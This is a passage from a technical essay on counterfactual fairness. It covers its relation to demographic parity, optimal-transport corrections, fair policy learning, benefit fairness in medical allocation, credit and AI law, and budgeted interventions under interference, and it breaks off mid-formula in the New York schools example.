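The proof that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity is sound if A shares no causes with anything else that affects the score. When a score is counterfactually fair, each member of one group would have had the same chance of every score had they belonged to the other group. The group as a whole would therefore have kept the same distribution of scores after the same change. Since the groups differ only in A and its effects, this is also the distribution that the other group actually has. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same result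 for the Berkeley graph. Where the assumption holds, unequal score distributions are enough to show that a system is not counterfactually fair.

The implication fails without the assumption. For example, a formula that uses the race of a person's mother can be counterfactually fair with respect to the person's own race and still give racial groups very different scores. Silva says that protecting the causes of A was never meant to be a general requirement, and that the 2017 paper's wording was confusing on this point. The implication also fails for path-specific fairness, since the invented university passed that test although it admitted 30% of women and 50% of men.

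The two sides disagree mainly about the proof in the other direction. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any score that satisfies demographic parity. They declare this score the estimate of the latent variable U and define the prediction as U. Parity makes U independent of A, and the formula does not use A, so the prediction stays the same when A changes.

Silva objects that calling a number U does not make it a cause of anything. Counterfactual fairness concerns what a person's features would have been with a different A, and the proof does not cover this. His counterexample gives each person two background factors, one for each value of A, and only the factor that matches the person's actual A takes effect. To apply the same idea to the equation X = A + U, where A is 1 or −1, let X = 1 + U₁ for people with A = 1 and X = −1 + U₂ for people with A = −1, where U₁ and U₂ are normally distributed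 with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The score X − A has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity whatever ρ is.

A person with A = 1 and X = 1.5 has a score of 0.5. With A = −1, this person's score would have been U₂, which has mean 0.5ρ and variance 1 − ρ² given A and X. If ρ = 1, the counterfactual score is 0.5 and the formula is fair. If ρ = 0, it could be anywhere in the range of scores. No data can show which value of ρ is right, even from an experiment that randomized A, because we observe only one of U₁ and U₂ for each person.

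Rosenblatt and Witter anticipated part of this, acknowledging an earlier result by Nilforoshan and colleagues that a score with demographic parity need not be counterfactually fair once the causal model is fixed. Their own theorem lets the designer choose the causal model after seeing the score. On this reading, the theorem is more a warning to regulators than a proof of equivalence, because a company that may pick its own causal model can present any score with demographic parity as counterfactually fair.

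The claim of equivalence has nevertheless spread. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) treats the equivalence as established and rejects counterfactual fairness partly because of it.

### Exact recovery of the background factors

Much of the dispute depends on whether A and X together determine a person's background factors. In the original equation X = A + U, they do, since U = X − A. Silva shows that any linear formula with demographic parity is then a multiple of X − A, which is also counterfactually fair. With two factors and ρ below 1, A and X determine only one of them, and parity no longer guarantees counterfactual fairness.

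Even with exact recovery, some formulas satisfy one requirement but not the other. If a designer gave members of one group the score U and members of the other −U, the two score distributions would match whenever U is symmetric around zero, but a person with U = 0.5 would score 0.5 in one world and −0.5 in the other.

Recovering U from A and X matters for FairLearning too. The supplement to the 2017 paper contains a second lemma: *a prediction satisfies demographic parity if A and X determine all the background factors it uses, and if any observed variables it uses are independent of A given those factors.* When A and X leave U uncertain, the designer cannot compute the fair quantity and has to report its average over the possible values of U.

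An invented example shows how this average can be unfair. Half of the students in each of two groups are strong (U = 1) and half are weak (U = 0). An exam reveals U perfectly in the first group, but it suits the second group so badly that everyone in it gets the same mark. FairLearning gives students in the first group a score of 1 or 0 and everyone in the second a score of 0.5. The mean score is 0.5 in both groups, but a college that admits students with scores above 0.6 takes half of the first group and nobody from the second. A strong student from the first group would have been rejected if they had belonged to the second. The formula uses only U, so it satisfies the lemma on non-descendants, but the score that the college can compute is unfair.

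At Level 3, the error terms can be recovered exactly, so the model's assumptions imply demographic parity. Data can therefore disprove these assumptions, as Kusner and colleagues note. Rosenblatt and Witter in effect tested them when they reran the law school experiment. Using the Kruskal–Wallis test, which looks for differences between groups in how their members rank, they found that the LSAT error terms differed clearly across the four combinations of race and sex (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸), as did the Level 3 predictions (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). Some of the additive model's advantage in accuracy may therefore have come from traces of race or sex in its inputs.

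The test found no difference between groups in the latent variable K (p = 0.95). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test can miss a difference in spread between groups with the same median, and the invented exam produces that kind of difference.

Silva responds that when a badly specified model fails the test, that is not an argument against the definition. This is correct, but a designer has to work with a specific model, and the better-performing of the two models in the 2017 paper failed the test.

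Rosenblatt and Witter also tried two simple corrections that need no causal model. One standardizes each person's ordinary score within their group and converts it to the scale of the whole population. The other does the same with percentiles. The corrections had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for Level 2, 0.908 for Level 3 and 0.881 for a regression on all features. Both keep the ordinary regression's ranking within each group, whereas the causal methods considerably reordered a sample of 40 Black men. Rosenblatt and Witter think that a stable order makes a system easier to trust.

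Silva finds the reshuffling unsurprising, because predictors that use different information about people will rank them differently. When he compared the ordinary regression's ranking with the students' actual first-year grades, the two also agreed poorly. There seems to be little reason for a fair method to preserve a ranking that predicts students' performance so poorly.

### Demographic parity at each level of ability

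Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues found a more exact connection between the two requirements in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026). They consider a student's ability V, which is independent of A, and assume the designer can compute it from A and X. Their counterfactual holds V fixed and redraws the noise in the features. They prove that a prediction is then counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies demographic parity among people with the same V.

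In standard structural models, by contrast, the two worlds share all noise by definition, as *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) points out. Its framework allows two worlds to share everything, nothing or any amount in between.

The equivalence lets a designer correct an existing predictor without retraining it. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving values as little as possible, and here it leads to a simple recipe:

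1. Divide students into narrow bands of ability.
2. Within a band, find the student's percentile among members of their own group.
3. Look up the score at that percentile in every group, and give the student the average, weighted by group size.

Suppose a girl's predicted grade of 13 puts her at the 80th percentile of girls in her band, and a boy at the 80th percentile of boys in the same band has a predicted grade of 15. If the groups are equally large, the adjusted prediction for both students is 14. With infinitely narrow bands and a perfect initial predictor, no other fair prediction has a smaller mean squared error.

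With real data the bands have some width, and the designer must estimate the percentiles from a limited number of people. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the remaining unfairness is at most a constant times (log n / n)^(1/3), where n is the number of people used for the correction. Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound takes eight times as many people. They also prove that no method can estimate the ideal fair predictor faster than n^(−1/3) in every case their assumptions allow. In their simulations, unfairness fell much faster than the bound.

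The guarantee applies only if V is independent of A and the designer knows how to compute V. It also requires bounded scores whose distribution changes smoothly with V.

Parity across the whole population is not enough, as their simulated data show. In these data, a feature rises with V in one group and falls with V in the other. Ordinary demographic parity then matches the highest scores in one group with the highest in the other, even though these scores belong to people at opposite ends of the ability range.

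| Method | RMSE | Unfairness at the same V | Gap in demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0058 | 0.3303 | 0.2433 |
| Prediction from V alone | 0.6416 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Ordinary demographic parity | 0.4946 | 0.0833 | 0.0001 |
| Parity at each level of V | 0.5853 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

Enforcing ordinary parity closed the gap between the groups but left a quarter of the unfairness at the same V. The new method removed nearly all of that unfairness. Its error was smaller than that of a prediction from V alone because it could still use the noise in the features, which also helped predict the outcome.

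On the law school data, with V estimated by the 2017 latent-variable model, the corrected predictor's error was 5.4% higher than the uncorrected predictor's, and it kept about 1% of the unfairness. A prediction from V alone had an error 8.6% higher. These figures probably make the methods look better than they are, because the estimate of V used each student's first-year grades as well as their GPA and LSAT. An admissions office does not have those grades, and Kusner and colleagues had ruled out using the outcome this way.

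The results also depended heavily on how the researchers estimated V. When they used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers, those numbers still contained information about race. The correction then left 20% of the unfairness and 77% of the gap in demographic parity. Training the network to make V independent of race largely solved this problem, but V being independent of race in the data does not show that it measures ability.

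Generali Lince and colleagues also compared methods under the stricter 2017 standard, which holds the noise fixed as well. They measured how much the same student's prediction changed when the protected attribute changed. The change was 0.136 before their correction and 0.148 after it, so the correction did not help by this standard. The method of Zhou and colleagues and a prediction from the latent variable alone both reduced the change to zero, but their errors were 1.057 and 1.095, compared with 1.038 for the transport method. A school that wants to promise each applicant the same score whatever their race should use one of those two methods and accept the larger error.

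## Listing the allowed actions and checking that a fair policy exists

An insurer that writes its own pricing formula can always make its predictions counterfactually fair. A school district that wants more pupils to take college entrance exams has less control, because it can pay for advanced classes but cannot decide how many pupils take the exam. The district chooses an action, Z. The outcome, Y, depends on Z and on everything else in the pupils' lives, including the effects of race.

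In their 2018 paper on interventions, Kusner and colleagues describe the ideal action as a perfect intervention, which deletes an arrow from the causal graph. If the district could delete an arrow on every path from race to exam-taking, the unfairness would disappear. Perfect interventions are often impossible in social policy, and most real actions only strengthen or weaken the effect of A on Y. A decision-maker therefore can't assume that a fair option exists.

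### Allowed actions and the fair subset

Before any fairness test, the allowed actions are everything the decision-maker can do given its budget, the law and what it controls in practice. Kusner and colleagues include doing nothing, because people have outcomes under that choice too. A policy is a rule that gives each person a probability of receiving each allowed action. The fair subset is the set of allowed policies that pass the counterfactual fairness test.

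Keeping the two lists separate helps when the fair subset is empty or contains only bad policies. The decision-maker can ask whether a larger budget or a new programme would create a better fair policy before it considers relaxing the test. The decision-maker can only run this check if it already knows roughly what each action does. A system that learns the effects as it goes has to discover the fair subset at the same time.

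### Equal treatment and equal results

A policy can be fair in the actions it assigns but unfair in the outcomes that follow, or the reverse. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines both kinds of fairness. Let x(a) be the features a person would have if their protected attribute were a, π(z | a, x) the probability that the policy assigns them action z, and f(a, x, z) their expected outcome under that action.

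*Action fairness* requires the same probability of every action in both worlds:

π(z | a, x(a)) = π(z | a′, x(a′)) for every z.

*Outcome fairness* requires the same expected outcome in both worlds, where Σ adds up over the actions:

Σ π(z | a, x(a)) f(a, x(a), z) = Σ π(z | a′, x(a′)) f(a′, x(a′), z).

In one example, Nancy applies to college with a test score of 59, but she would have scored 50 if she were a man. Action fairness requires that a woman with 59 and a man with 50 have the same chance of admission. Outcome fairness requires that Nancy have the same chance of graduating with honours as she would if she were a man.

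Action fairness is the 2017 definition applied to policies. A decision-maker can usually achieve it, if necessary with a lottery that gives everyone the same odds. Outcome fairness depends on how people respond. A job training programme can admit two groups at the same rate, yet members of one may benefit less because they have no transport or have to look after relatives. An insurer can charge two groups the same premium but pay one group's claims more slowly.

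### An example with two actions, then three

Suppose that higher outcomes are better, that people differ only in their protected attribute A, and that nothing in the model influences A. Then the average outcome in the other group equals the outcome a person could have expected with the other value of A.

| Action | Expected outcome if A = 1 | Expected outcome if A = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | 6 |
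| Do nothing | 2 | 4 |

Action fairness requires one probability of treatment, p, for both groups. Their expected outcomes are 2 + 8p and 4 + 2p, which are equal only when p = 1/3, where both are about 4.7. This is the only policy that is fair in both senses, but it is a bad one because treating everyone would raise these outcomes to 10 and 6. Kusner and colleagues warn of an extreme version of this problem, in which a policy removes unfairness by crashing the economy so that everyone has zero income.

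Equalizing results requires a smaller loss if the decision-maker may treat the groups at different rates. Treating everyone with A = 0 and half of those with A = 1 gives both groups an average result of 6. Compared with treating everyone, this leaves the average for A = 0 unchanged and lowers the average for A = 1 by 4.

Now suppose that doing nothing gives the group with A = 1 an outcome of 5 instead of 2, while the group with A = 0 still gets 4. If both groups are treated with the same probability p, their expected outcomes are 5 + 5p and 4 + 2p. The group with A = 1 is ahead by 1 + 3p, so no common probability makes the outcomes equal. But treating everyone with A = 0 and one in five of those with A = 1 gives both groups an expected outcome of 6.

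A new programme that gives 7 to people with A = 1 and 9 to people with A = 0 makes equal treatment and equal results compatible again. If everyone has a 1/3 chance of treatment and otherwise enters the programme, the expected outcomes are

1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 7 = 8 and 1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 9 = 8.

If the groups are the same size, the average is 8, the same as if everybody were treated. Compared with treating everybody, one group loses 2 and the other gains 2.

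### When a fair policy exists

The programme helps because it favours the group that does worse under the other two actions. An action's gap is the expected outcome for A = 1 minus the expected outcome for A = 0. The gap is 4 for treatment, 1 for doing nothing (in the second version) and −2 for the programme. If the probability of each action is the same for everyone, the overall gap is the average of these gaps, weighted by those probabilities. It cannot be zero if the gaps are all positive or all negative.

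Bian and colleagues prove this for two actions. Let g(x, z) be the gap of action z among people with features x. A policy that is fair in both senses exists if and only if, for all x,

g(x, treat) × g(x, do nothing) ≤ 0.

In the first version of the example the product is 4 × (−2) = −8, and in the second it is 4 × 1 = 4. With two actions, any fair policy that exists is provably unique unless both gaps are zero, in which case any common probability will do. The decision-maker in the first version therefore has no fair alternative to 4.7. With three actions there may be many fair policies. For example, doing nothing with probability two-thirds and choosing the programme with probability one-third also equalises the outcomes, but at about 5.7 instead of 8.

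Outcome fairness alone is easier to achieve. For two actions, Bian and colleagues show that it is possible in exactly two situations:

- **One action is better for both groups.** The group that does worse under this action must still do at least as well as either group would under the other action. In the second version, treatment gives the worse-off group 6, and doing nothing gives at most 5.
- **Each group does better under a different action.** Each group must then do at least as well as the other group under the action that suits it.

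In both situations, the ranges of outcomes that the decision-maker can give the two groups overlap. In the second version, the ranges are 5 to 10 for one group and 4 to 6 for the other. If doing nothing gave 7 and 4, the ranges would be 7 to 10 and 4 to 6, and no policy could equalise the outcomes.

These theorems compare people who have the same features. Bian and colleagues call this standard equal opportunity, though that name usually refers to a different criterion. As the red-car example showed, matching on features misleads when A affects them. An appendix to their paper therefore gives counterfactual versions, which compare each person's outcomes under x(1) and x(0). The appendix omits the proof because it is similar. In these versions, the condition has to hold for essentially every person. If one kind of person would do better with A = 1 under every allowed action, no policy can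 be exactly fair in both senses.

### Getting as close as possible

Because the condition will often fail, Bian and colleagues also give a method for finding approximately fair policies. They measure action unfairness by the average squared difference between a person's probability of treatment in the actual and counterfactual worlds, and outcome unfairness in the same way, using expected outcomes. To compute the counterfactual features, they assume an additive error model, as in Level 3 of the previous section.

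The method discards any policy if another is at least as fair on both measures and fairer on one. The remaining policies form a Pareto set, from which the method picks the one most valuable to the decision-maker. Value and fairness can refer to different outcomes. For example, an insurer might maximise revenue while equalising its customers' welfare.

To find the Pareto set, Bian and colleagues minimise the larger of the two weighted unfairness scores and repeat this with many different weights. Minimising the weighted sum instead can miss good compromises. Suppose three policies have scores of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). With both weights at 0.5, the sums are 5, 6 and 5, and no other weights make the middle policy the best. The larger weighted scores are 5, 3 and 5, so minimising the larger score picks the middle policy.

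The method puts fairness first and uses value only to choose among the remaining policies. When there are two actions and a policy exists that is fair in both senses, this policy beats all others, so it is the only one left. Bian and colleagues present it as a strength that their method finds such a policy automatically. In the first version of the example, however, the method would choose a policy that gives each group 4.7 over one that gives them 10 and 6. A decision-maker should therefore check whether the chosen policy leaves everyone worse off than a less equal one would.

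They tested the method on two sets of real records, with sex as the protected attribute. One covers 18,276 policyholders in Belgian motor insurance, and the action is to classify a driver as low or high risk. The other covers 335 North American undergraduates who applied to an entrepreneurship programme. There the action is admission, and the outcome is whether the student went on to work for a start-up. These are the results under the counterfactual definitions:

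| Method | Insurance: value | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness | Training: value | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | −9.38 | 0.38 | 1.10 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Action fairness only | −10.40 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Outcome fairness only | −10.23 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Both, by weighted sum | −10.40 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
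| Both, by Bian and colleagues' method | −10.18 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

In the insurance data, their method removed most of both kinds of unfairness. The researchers describe the loss of revenue as modest, but their method's value of −10.18 is much closer to those of the other fair methods than to the unconstrained −9.38. Requiring only outcome fairness gave almost the same result on all three measures. The dataset contained no premiums, so the researchers generated them with a formula that depends partly on the customer's sex. Part of the disparity therefore comes from their formula, and the experiment provides little evidence of how unfair real premiums are.

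In the training data, a budget created a conflict between value and fairness. Without a cap, the best policy was to admit everybody, which treats men and women identically. When Bian and colleagues capped admissions at 179, the number the programme had actually admitted, the best policy became very unequal. Under the cap, their method greatly reduced the difference in treatment while giving up almost no value. The weighted sum did the same, which suggests that their more elaborate search made little difference here.

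### Fair decisions aimed at a later outcome

A hospital that allocates surgery may not want to equalise results between groups if it could save more lives by ignoring the gap. In *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, Plecko and Bareinboim ask what fairness requires of decisions like these, where the decision-maker has a legitimate aim of maximising an outcome but can treat only a limited share of people.

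In their example, a clinical team can operate on about half of its cancer patients and wants as many as possible to survive for two years. It knows each patient's sex and the severity of the illness on a scale from 0 to 1. The *benefit* of surgery is how much it increases a patient's probability of survival, given what the team knows about them. For both sexes the benefit is one-third of the severity, so surgery raises a patient's chance of survival by 20 percentage points if the severity is 0.6.

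Principal fairness requires a surgical team to operate at equal rates on the men and women whose lives surgery would save. A team that knew whether each patient would survive with surgery and without it could meet this requirement, but a real team sees only one of those outcomes for each patient. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that, in general, no one can determine from records or experiments whether a policy satisfies principal fairness.

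They propose *benefit fairness* instead, which requires that men and women with the same estimated benefit have the same chance of surgery. The procedure is simple:

1. Estimate the benefit for every combination of characteristics.
2. If the budget covers everybody with a positive benefit, treat them all.
3. Otherwise, treat patients in order of benefit until the budget runs out. If several are tied at the cutoff, hold a lottery with the same odds for both sexes.

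There is always a benefit-fair policy whose expected outcome is provably at least as good as that of any other policy within the budget. A policy that is fair in both of Bian and colleagues' senses, however, may not exist or may be harmful.

Benefit fairness is also a weak requirement. The team operates on patients with a severity above 0.5. This includes 75% of the men and 25% of the women. Of the patients whom surgery would save, seven-eighths of the men and half of the women receive it. The women are less ill on average because regular screening leads to earlier diagnosis. Since sex affects severity, the policy is not counterfactually fair. In the example's equations, a woman with a severity of 0.4 would have had a severity of 0.8 if she were a man, and the team would have operated.

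Plecko and Bareinboim suggest splitting the disparity into causal paths. Here the whole difference of 50 percentage points comes through severity. If the team considers this path unfair, it can estimate the benefit each woman would have had if her sex had not affected her severity, and rank patients by that figure. This requires assuming that the women would have kept their order of severity if they had been men. Plecko and Bareinboim call this stricter requirement *causal benefit fairness*, and in this example it gives men and women equal rates of surgery.

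The adjustment also leads to choices that are difficult to defend. The woman with a severity of 0.4 is now treated as if it were 0.8 and ranks above a man with 0.7, although surgery would raise her chance of survival by 13 percentage points and his by 23. If the team performed 500 operations among 500 men and 500 women, the equations imply that surgery would save about 116 lives instead of 125. The women's lower rate of surgery reflects better health, so it's hard to call that rate a disadvantage. The adjustment makes more sense when a group benefits less from a treatment because of past neglect, such as poor earlier care.

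A compromise is to keep the real benefits but limit the gap between the shares of men and women who have the operation. With a maximum gap of about 20 percentage points, the team would operate on men whose benefit is at least 0.21 and women whose benefit is at least 0.12, which covers roughly 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Like the adjusted ranking, this requires the team to apply a different rule to each sex.

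### The law as a limit on actions

Anti-discrimination laws often forbid such rules, which removes them from the list of allowed actions. In the three-action example, a ban on using A would rule out treating the groups at different rates. The decision-maker could still choose at random between treatment and the new programme, because everyone would face the same probabilities and nobody would need to record group membership.

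A ban on using A does more damage when A affects the features. In the red-car example, the fair formula was 3X − 3A. An insurer that may use only X can choose 1.5X, which is unfair, or charge everyone a single premium, which is the only linear formula in X that passes the test. The average squared error is 0 for 3X − 3A, 4.5 for 1.5X and 9 for the single premium. A fair policy still exists under the ban, but it uses none of the available information about risk.

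US lenders face such a ban under Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) rules implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless the law permits or requires it. Age is a partial exception, because a statistically sound scoring system may use it but must treat applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones. A lender could therefore correct for age to help older applicants but not to disadvantage them.

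On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if a practice had a discriminatory effect and no adequate justification. According to the summary on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the rule also stops lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes. These programmes offer credit to groups with particular needs, and had given lenders a way to add an action aimed at a disadvantaged group.

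The changes took effect on 21 July 2026. Neutral criteria can still be illegal if a lender designs or applies them as proxies to intentionally advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic. Otherwise, a lender whose data resembled the red-car example could use 1.5X under Regulation B but not 3X − 3A, while counterfactual fairness requires the opposite. The regulation allows for self-tests with information that a lender may not use to evaluate applicants, so a lender should still be able to use A to check a formula, even though it may not use A to correct it.

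Two lawsuits could change the legal position again. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued over the rule in May 2026 but did not ask the court to suspend it, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Both concern the effects test, the special programmes and the rules on discouraging applicants. A win for the plaintiffs could make 1.5X risky again, but it would not by itself allow a lender to put race into an ordinary scoring formula.

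EU data-protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as race or health, so developers may find it hard to test for counterfactual fairness. The EU's AI Act contains an exception for detecting and correcting bias, which an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 widened. The exception is now in a new Article 4a and is no longer limited to providers of high-risk systems (Cobalt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). It covers providers and deployers of all AI systems and models (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Legislators kept the condition that the use of such data be strictly necessary, although the European Commission had proposed a looser one.

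The exception should help an organisation find out whether race affects its decisions and retrain a system that fails the test. It is less clear that "correcting bias" includes entering each applicant's race into a live formula such as 3X − 3A, especially if a formula without race would be nearly as fair. Many of the Act's other obligations do not apply yet. The amendment moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The official timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

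## Choosing interventions under a budget while limiting unfair advantage

The previous section's conditions for a fair policy assume that a person's outcome depends only on the action they receive. This assumption often fails when a public body hands out money. If it pays for a calculus teacher at one school, pupils at the school next door may also be able to join the class, and no other school can use that money. Kusner, Russell and colleagues (2019) developed a method for such cases in *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact*. It finds the allocation with the highest total benefit among those that fit the budget and leave nobody too far ahead because of race or sex.

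### The discriminatory impact problem

Kusner and colleagues distinguish the *discriminatory prediction problem*, which is how to make predictions fair, from the *discriminatory impact problem*, which is how to reduce discrimination in the real-world effects of decisions. They define an impact as an event that results partly from decisions somebody controls and partly from other factors, which may be biased. They cite a 2018 result by Liu and colleagues that correcting predictions can lead to worse impacts than leaving them alone.

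Suppose there are n people, and person i has protected attribute aᵢ and features xᵢ. Let zᵢ be 1 if person i receives the intervention and 0 if not, and let z be the list of these choices for all n people. Let Yᵢ(a, z) be the outcome person i would have with protected attribute a if the decision-maker chose z, where higher values are better. The outcome is written as a function of the whole list because one person's intervention can affect another person's outcome, which is called *interference*.

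The *counterfactual privilege* of person i, compared with another value a′, is

cᵢ(a′) = E[Yᵢ(aᵢ, z) | Aᵢ = aᵢ, Xᵢ = xᵢ] − E[Yᵢ(a′, z) | Aᵢ = aᵢ, Xᵢ = xᵢ],

where E stands for the expected value. Both terms use the same z, so the difference is what the person gains from their protected attribute while everybody's interventions stay as they are. The decision-maker chooses z to maximise

Σᵢ E[Yᵢ(aᵢ, z) | Aᵢ = aᵢ, Xᵢ = xᵢ]

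subject to two limits:

- Σᵢ zᵢ ≤ b, where b is the number of interventions the budget covers.
- cᵢ(a′) < τ for every person i and every other value a′, where τ is the tolerance.

### A subsidy for one of two people

In their 2018 paper on interventions, Kusner and colleagues give a small example. A housing programme can pay for one person to move to a neighbourhood with good transport links. There are two candidates, one from a majority group and one from a minority that faces discrimination. The outcome is income over the next ten years, in thousands of dollars:

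Yᵢ = Xᵢ + 100Zᵢ + 50Zᵢ × [1 if i belongs to the majority] + Uᵢ.

X measures professional qualifications, and U averages zero. The subsidy adds 100 to anybody's income and another 50 for a member of the majority. If race does not affect qualifications, the options are as follows:

| Who receives the subsidy | Income added in total | Privilege of the majority member | Privilege of the minority member |
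|---|---|---|---|
| The majority member | 150 | 50 | 0 |
| The minority member | 100 | 0 | −50 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A subsidised majority member gains 150 but would have gained 100 as a member of the minority, so their privilege is 50. A subsidised minority member gains 100 but would have gained 150 as a member of the majority, so their privilege is −50. Someone without the subsidy would have the same income in either group, so their privilege is 0.

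If τ is above 50, every option is allowed and the majority member gets the subsidy. If τ is positive but no higher than 50, giving the subsidy to the majority member is not allowed, so the minority member gets it, which lowers total income by 50. At τ = 0, even doing nothing is not allowed, because it gives a privilege of exactly zero and privilege must be below τ. The 2018 paper therefore requires τ to be positive.

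Kusner and colleagues say that without a cap, the majority member wins even if the minority member is better qualified by up to 50 units. But their equation implies that the majority member wins however large the difference in qualifications is, because qualifications add the same amount to total income whoever moves.

The cap limits how much people gain from their protected attribute but not how much they lose. Kusner and colleagues decided against limiting the absolute difference because this would penalise people who would have done better with a different race. In the table, a limit of 30 on the absolute difference would also exclude the minority member, whose difference is −50, so nobody would get the subsidy.

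When the cap changes the decision, it does so by taking the candidates' race into account, which a law like Regulation B would probably forbid.

The 2018 paper also gives a version with interference. When a member of the majority moves away with a subsidy, property prices in the old neighbourhood fall, and a neighbour without a subsidy loses 10. Subsidising the majority member now adds 140 in total, which is still more than 100. But the neighbour's privilege remains zero, because they would lose the same 10 if they belonged to the majority. Their loss depends on the race of the person who moved, while their counterfactual privilege is calculated by changing only their own race. The cap therefore does not limit this kind of harm, although the total includes it.

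### The published example, checked for both people

The 2019 version of the example uses annual income in five years and lists each candidate's income under both allocations. The two candidates have identical qualifications. Kusner and colleagues reason that, since the two differ only in race, each reasonably approximates the other's counterfactual self. They set the cap, τ, to zero. If the majority member gets the subsidy, that person is $90,000 ahead of the other, which violates the cap. If the minority member gets it, that person's privilege is −$10,000, which they conclude satisfies the cap.

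The cap applies to every person, but Kusner, Russell and colleagues checked only the one who gets the subsidy. When the minority member moves, the majority member stays behind with $60,000, compared with the minority member's $50,000. By the paper's comparison, the majority member's privilege is then $10,000, so this allocation violates a cap of zero too. They repeat the example in conference slides with two high schools in place of the two people, and again check only the school that receives the funding.

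The comparison itself also departs from the definition. Counterfactual privilege changes a person's race and leaves the interventions alone, so a subsidised person must still have the subsidy in the counterfactual world. The paper compares a person who has the subsidy with one who doesn't. A closer stand-in for the majority member with a subsidy is the minority member with a subsidy, who earns $50,000. This is still an approximation, because the two people have different neighbours, but it gives quite different results:

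| | Majority member subsidised | Minority member subsidised |
|---|---|---|
| Income of the majority member | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Income of the minority member | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Total income | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| Majority member's privilege, paper's comparison | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Majority member's privilege, same subsidy in both worlds | $50,000 | $50,000 |

On the last line, the majority member is $50,000 ahead under both allocations (100,000 − 50,000 in one and 60,000 − 10,000 in the other). Any τ therefore permits both allocations or neither. The totals are also equal, so the method does not rank either one above the other.

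Most readers will still feel that the second allocation is fairer, I suspect because it leaves the two people $10,000 apart instead of $90,000. But counterfactual privilege doesn't measure the gap between two actual people. The 2018 example illustrates the method better, because there the cap does distinguish between the options when applied to everybody.

### Solving the problem as a linear program

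A decision-maker can check every option by hand when there are only two people, but there are more than 10³⁷ ways to choose which 25 of 345 schools to fund. Interference makes the search harder, because the benefit of funding one school depends on which of its neighbours also get money.

Kusner and colleagues rewrite the task as a mixed-integer linear program, in which the objective and all the limits are sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers, and some variables must be whole numbers. Good software for these problems already exists. The rewriting relies on each person's outcome depending on only a few interventions, K in total, including the person's own. These K yes-or-no choices can form 2ᴷ patterns. For each person i and pattern j, the causal model supplies in advance the expected outcome, mᵢⱼ, and the privilege compared with a′, dᵢⱼ(a′).

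A new variable, hᵢⱼ, equals 1 if pattern j is the one that occurs around person i, and 0 otherwise. The program is then to maximise

Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢⱼ mᵢⱼ

subject to these limits:

- Σⱼ hᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ(a′) < τ for every i and a′.
- hᵢⱼ ≤ zₖ for each k that receives the intervention in pattern j.
- hᵢⱼ ≤ 1 − zₖ for each k that does not receive it in pattern j.
- Σⱼ hᵢⱼ = 1 for every i.
- Σᵢ zᵢ ≤ b, with every zᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

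The second, third and fourth limits make h agree with z. In the housing example, the patterns are (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), with the majority member listed first. If z is (0,1), the second limit sets h to zero for both patterns that give the majority member a subsidy, and the third does the same for (0,0). Since the values of h must add up to 1, h is 1 for the pattern (0,1). Only z has to be restricted to whole numbers, because the limits then determine h.

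The outcome equation can have any form because the program uses only its values for each pattern, but the number of patterns doubles with every additional neighbour. The problem is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, and the running time can grow exponentially in the worst case. But in the New York experiment, the software needed less than five minutes for each setting. The 2018 paper argues that an exact solution matters because an approximate one could turn a fair allocation into an unfair one.

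The same program can handle other fairness rules if they take the form of an equation or inequality. The 2019 paper mentions parity between groups, and also maximising the outcomes of minorities alone.

### Calculus courses in New York

In the experiment's hypothetical scenario, the US Department of Education pays for calculus teachers at 25 of 345 New York City high schools to get more pupils to college. The outcome is the share of a school's pupils who take the SAT or ACT, the two main college entrance exams. Schools take the place of people in the method, and the protected attribute is a school's racial make-up, measured by its shares of Black, Hispanic and white pupils.

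Pupils can sometimes take classes at other schools, so a course may affect exam-taking at any school that has the funded school among its five nearest. The expected outcome of school i is

E[Yᵢ(a, z)] = α(a)Cᵢ(z) + β(a)Pᵢ(z) + γ(a)Fᵢ + θ(a).

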